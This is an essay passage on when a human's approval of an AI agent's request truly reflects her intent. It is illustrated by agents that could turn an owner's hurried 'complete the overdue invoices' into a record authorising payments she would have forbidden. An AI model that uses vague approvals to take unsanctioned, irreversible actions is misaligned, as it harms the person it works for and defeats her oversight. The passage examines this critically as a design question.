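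The best counterargument is that an approval records her answer to a question somebody else wrote. A decides which facts to show her, the companies decide when to ask, and she may have two minutes to answer and forty other requests waiting. She might approve "complete the overdue invoices" because she thinks it means finishing the paperwork. X could then produce a record that she authorised the payments, although everyone would have agreed before the approval that she had forbidden them. Her misunderstanding would be treated as permission even though the agents had followed every rule about whose instructions to follow.

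Each argument seems right about a different kind of request. An approval preserves intent when it is for a particular act, is given before that act becomes irreversible, and is based on the facts most likely to change the answer, but it replaces intent when it covers whatever the agents may later decide to do. If A asked, "Shall I finish the invoices?", the owner would probably say yes quickly. If A asked instead whether to send $20,000 to a supplier whose bank account had changed since last month, she would be much more likely to phone the supplier first.
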